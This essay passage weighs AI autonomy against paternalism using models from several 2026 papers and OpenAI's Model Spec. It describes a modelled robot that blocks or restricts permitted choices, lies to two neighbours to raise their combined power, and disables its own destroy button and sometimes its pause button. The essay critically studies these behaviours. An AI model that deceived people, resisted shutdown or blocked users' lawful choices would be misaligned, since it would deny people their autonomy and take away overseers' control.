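The robot's mildest response is to ask the person whether she is sure. Suppose she wants one of two tasks done but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each exchange takes a little time. In the 2026 model, her chance of getting what she wants, reduced slightly for delay, is about 89% if the robot obeys at once and about 96% if it asks her to confirm once. Asking twice gives a slightly lower figure than asking once because of the extra delay. The robot should therefore ask once and then obey.

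It would also limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long lists. Take someone who picks the option she wants 88% of the time when there are two:

| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Equivalent number of certain options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.55 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 45% | 2.03 |

A list of about six options is best for her. Someone less prone to error would get a longer list. The robot decides how much choice to offer based on how often people choose wrongly, as the legislator did when he capped investments.

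The robot is much stricter when a mistake would be permanent. Heitzig and Potham imagine a pill that would put a woman in a permanent coma. Suppose she can achieve 100 goals without the pill and 101 if she has it available. If we score her power at each moment as minus one divided by the number of goals she can achieve, having the pill improves her score from −1/100 to −1/101, a gain of about 0.0001. If she took it, her score would drop to −1. When the robot gives each moment 99% of the weight of the one before, the permanent loss adds up to about 98. It should therefore let her have the pill only if her chance of taking it at each moment is below about one in a million.

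The robot would let her keep the pill only if she almost certainly wouldn't use it. Its decision doesn't depend on whether taking the pill would be a mistake. It would treat a patient in unbearable pain who has thought about it for a year the same as one in a moment of panic, if they are equally likely to take the pill. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham add, without a formal analysis, that the robot would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others.

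The woman's savings raise the same problem in a milder form. Suppose they would let her achieve any one of four goals, including backing the restaurant, which gives her two bits of power. Blocking the restaurant would leave her three goals, or 1.58 bits, whereas losing the money on it would leave her none. The bank would therefore have a reason to block the transfer if she was likely to make it. But phoning her first would be better, because it would reduce her chance of a mistake and leave all four goals open.

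A power maximiser and a welfare maximiser that gives freedom no weight would often disagree about what to prevent:

| Choice | Her welfare | Her later options | Welfare maximiser | Power maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in a dull job she could leave at any time | Lower | Unchanged | Prevents it | Leaves her alone |
| Takes lifelong vows and never regrets them | Higher | Far fewer | Leaves her alone | Has reason to prevent it |
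| Puts her savings into the restaurant | Lower | Fewer | Prevents it | Has reason to prevent it |

The power maximiser protects people's broad freedom to make mistakes they can undo. But like any optimiser whose only goal is to keep options open, it also restricts good commitments.

The 2026 paper suggests a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. If it learned that the woman cared far more about backing her friend than about owning a flat, it would count blocking the restaurant as a greater loss. As it learned more, it would do less to protect options she was unlikely to want.

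### Deception and the pause button

Heitzig and Potham accept that the robot might deceive people about one another. In one of their examples, two people do better overall if both cooperate, but each would rather leave the work to the other. The example could describe two neighbours deciding whether to clear a snowy road. If neither clears it, each has a one in six chance of getting to work. If only one does, he has a one in three chance and the other is certain to arrive. If both do, each has a three in four chance.

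A neighbour who expects the other to stay in bed will clear the road, since working alone gives a one in three chance and staying in bed gives one in six. So the robot can get both of them outside by making each believe that the other won't come, and this lie raises its measure of their combined power. If they had accurate beliefs, one would do all the work and have only a one in three chance.

Neither neighbour loses an option, but each chooses for a reason the robot invented. People who want to run their own lives would object to this even if it got them to work more often. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for the gap between what people believe about one another and what they actually do. That might help, but the robot would then avoid lying because of the penalty, not because its goal is to give people power.

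The robot might also stop people from switching it off. In their model, it usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, since destruction would permanently end its help. Suppose the person can achieve 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance of pressing each button whenever she can. The robot would leave the destroy button disabled however well she could manage alone. If her chance of pressing that button were 0.1%, the robot would enable it only if she could achieve at least 92 of the goals alone. It would also disable the pause button if she could achieve hardly anything without the robot.

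This is worrying because the person who depends most on the robot has the least control over it. She may also have good reasons to want to destroy it. For example, she may have discovered that its estimate of her power is wrong.

They also concede that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand, and that it might shift power from some people to others, or from one time to another. They say it is unclear whether any of these effects is undesirable, since each would occur only when it increased people's combined power. But this defence assumes that combined power is the right measure, which the side effects give reason to doubt. Someone who thinks that deception is wrong, or that people should always be able to turn off a machine, will take these cases as evidence that the measure leaves something out.

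*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) instead keeps welfare as the goal and counts rights as part of it. Each person's welfare depends on what she consumes, her rights to make choices, and the institutions she lives under. Some rights can be traded at a price. Others are protected, and Perrier holds these fixed when he compares outcomes. A right to invest badly would be part of welfare if people could sell it, and would work more like a limit if it were protected. The model can represent the woman's right either way, but somebody has to decide which kind it is.

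### Stated wishes and long-term flourishing

An assistant that people talk to every day may have to choose between what they ask for and what would be good for them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It argues that systems trained only to satisfy preferences can serve people badly, because users may prefer flattery to the truth or a quick answer to understanding.

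They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want expert judgement but make the final decision. They would let an assistant resist a passing wish that conflicts with a user's stated long-term goals. But they distinguish "consented guidance", where the user has authorised this resistance, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces the goals. People who just want their instructions carried out should have that option too.

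The distinction works well if the woman has told her assistant to stop her from making impulsive investments. The assistant may then remind her of that instruction and ask her to wait a day. The distinction works less well if she has thought about the restaurant for months and no longer wants the safeguard. The assistant would have to decide whether she has changed her mind or is having the kind of impulse she warned it about.

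Laukkonen and colleagues also leave open when an assistant may act on a user's implied long-term good instead of her stated goals. This question matters more than whether she wants guidance. An assistant that holds her to a goal she stated is helping her carry out her own plan, even if this annoys her. One that infers a goal she never stated might reach the same conclusion as a paternalist and describe that conclusion as hers.

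One proposal would let communities as well as individuals choose what an assistant should promote. Mill, who counted public opinion as a form of compulsion, would probably have objected. If a religious community chose an assistant that discouraged members from leaving, most might have consented, but a member who wanted to leave would not have. Individuals would need to be able to change its settings for themselves.

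Many people would also never change the default settings, just as employees tend to stay in the pension plan they start in. If they left the standard guidance on, that would be only weak evidence that they wanted it.

One measure that Laukkonen and colleagues discuss is whether an assistant helps a user finish a task while building the user's skills to do it alone later. An assistant that showed the woman how to read the restaurant's accounts would do well on this measure, but one that quietly handled all her investments would not, even if it never lost her any money.

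### What OpenAI's rules say about risky choices

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company aims to minimise harm and to maximise users' autonomy where this is "safe and feasible". When OpenAI announced an update to the rules, it said that one part explains how a model should balance users' autonomy with precautions against helping to cause harm or abuse.

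Mill distinguished harm to oneself from harm to others, but these general principles don't. If "safe" means safe only for other people, a model should help the woman invest once it has warned her. If it also means safe for her, the model might have a reason to refuse.

More specific rules cover some of the most serious cases. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, lists instructions to try to prevent imminent real-world harm and not to encourage self-harm. A model can follow the self-harm instruction without stopping anyone from doing anything. The instruction on imminent harm requires more, but a restaurant that will probably close within the year is not an obvious example of such harm.

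The rules also differ in whether users can change them. OpenAI lets users override some defaults, but not root-level rules. A warning about risky investments would be a soft intervention if it were a default that the woman could turn off. If a root-level rule stopped the model from helping with such investments, she could not choose to have its help.

Publishing the rules partly meets Yudkowsky's standard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. A user who knows when her assistant will refuse can make other plans. But the rules have changed substantially since the first version in 2024, and a model still has to interpret words like "safe" and "harm" in each conversation. Its behaviour is therefore less predictable than gravity, and less predictable even than most judges' rulings.

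How much a refusal matters depends on what the assistant controls. If it only gives advice, the woman can ignore it and fill in the transfer form herself. If it makes all her payments and she has no other way to send the money by Friday, its refusal has the same effect as the bank's block.
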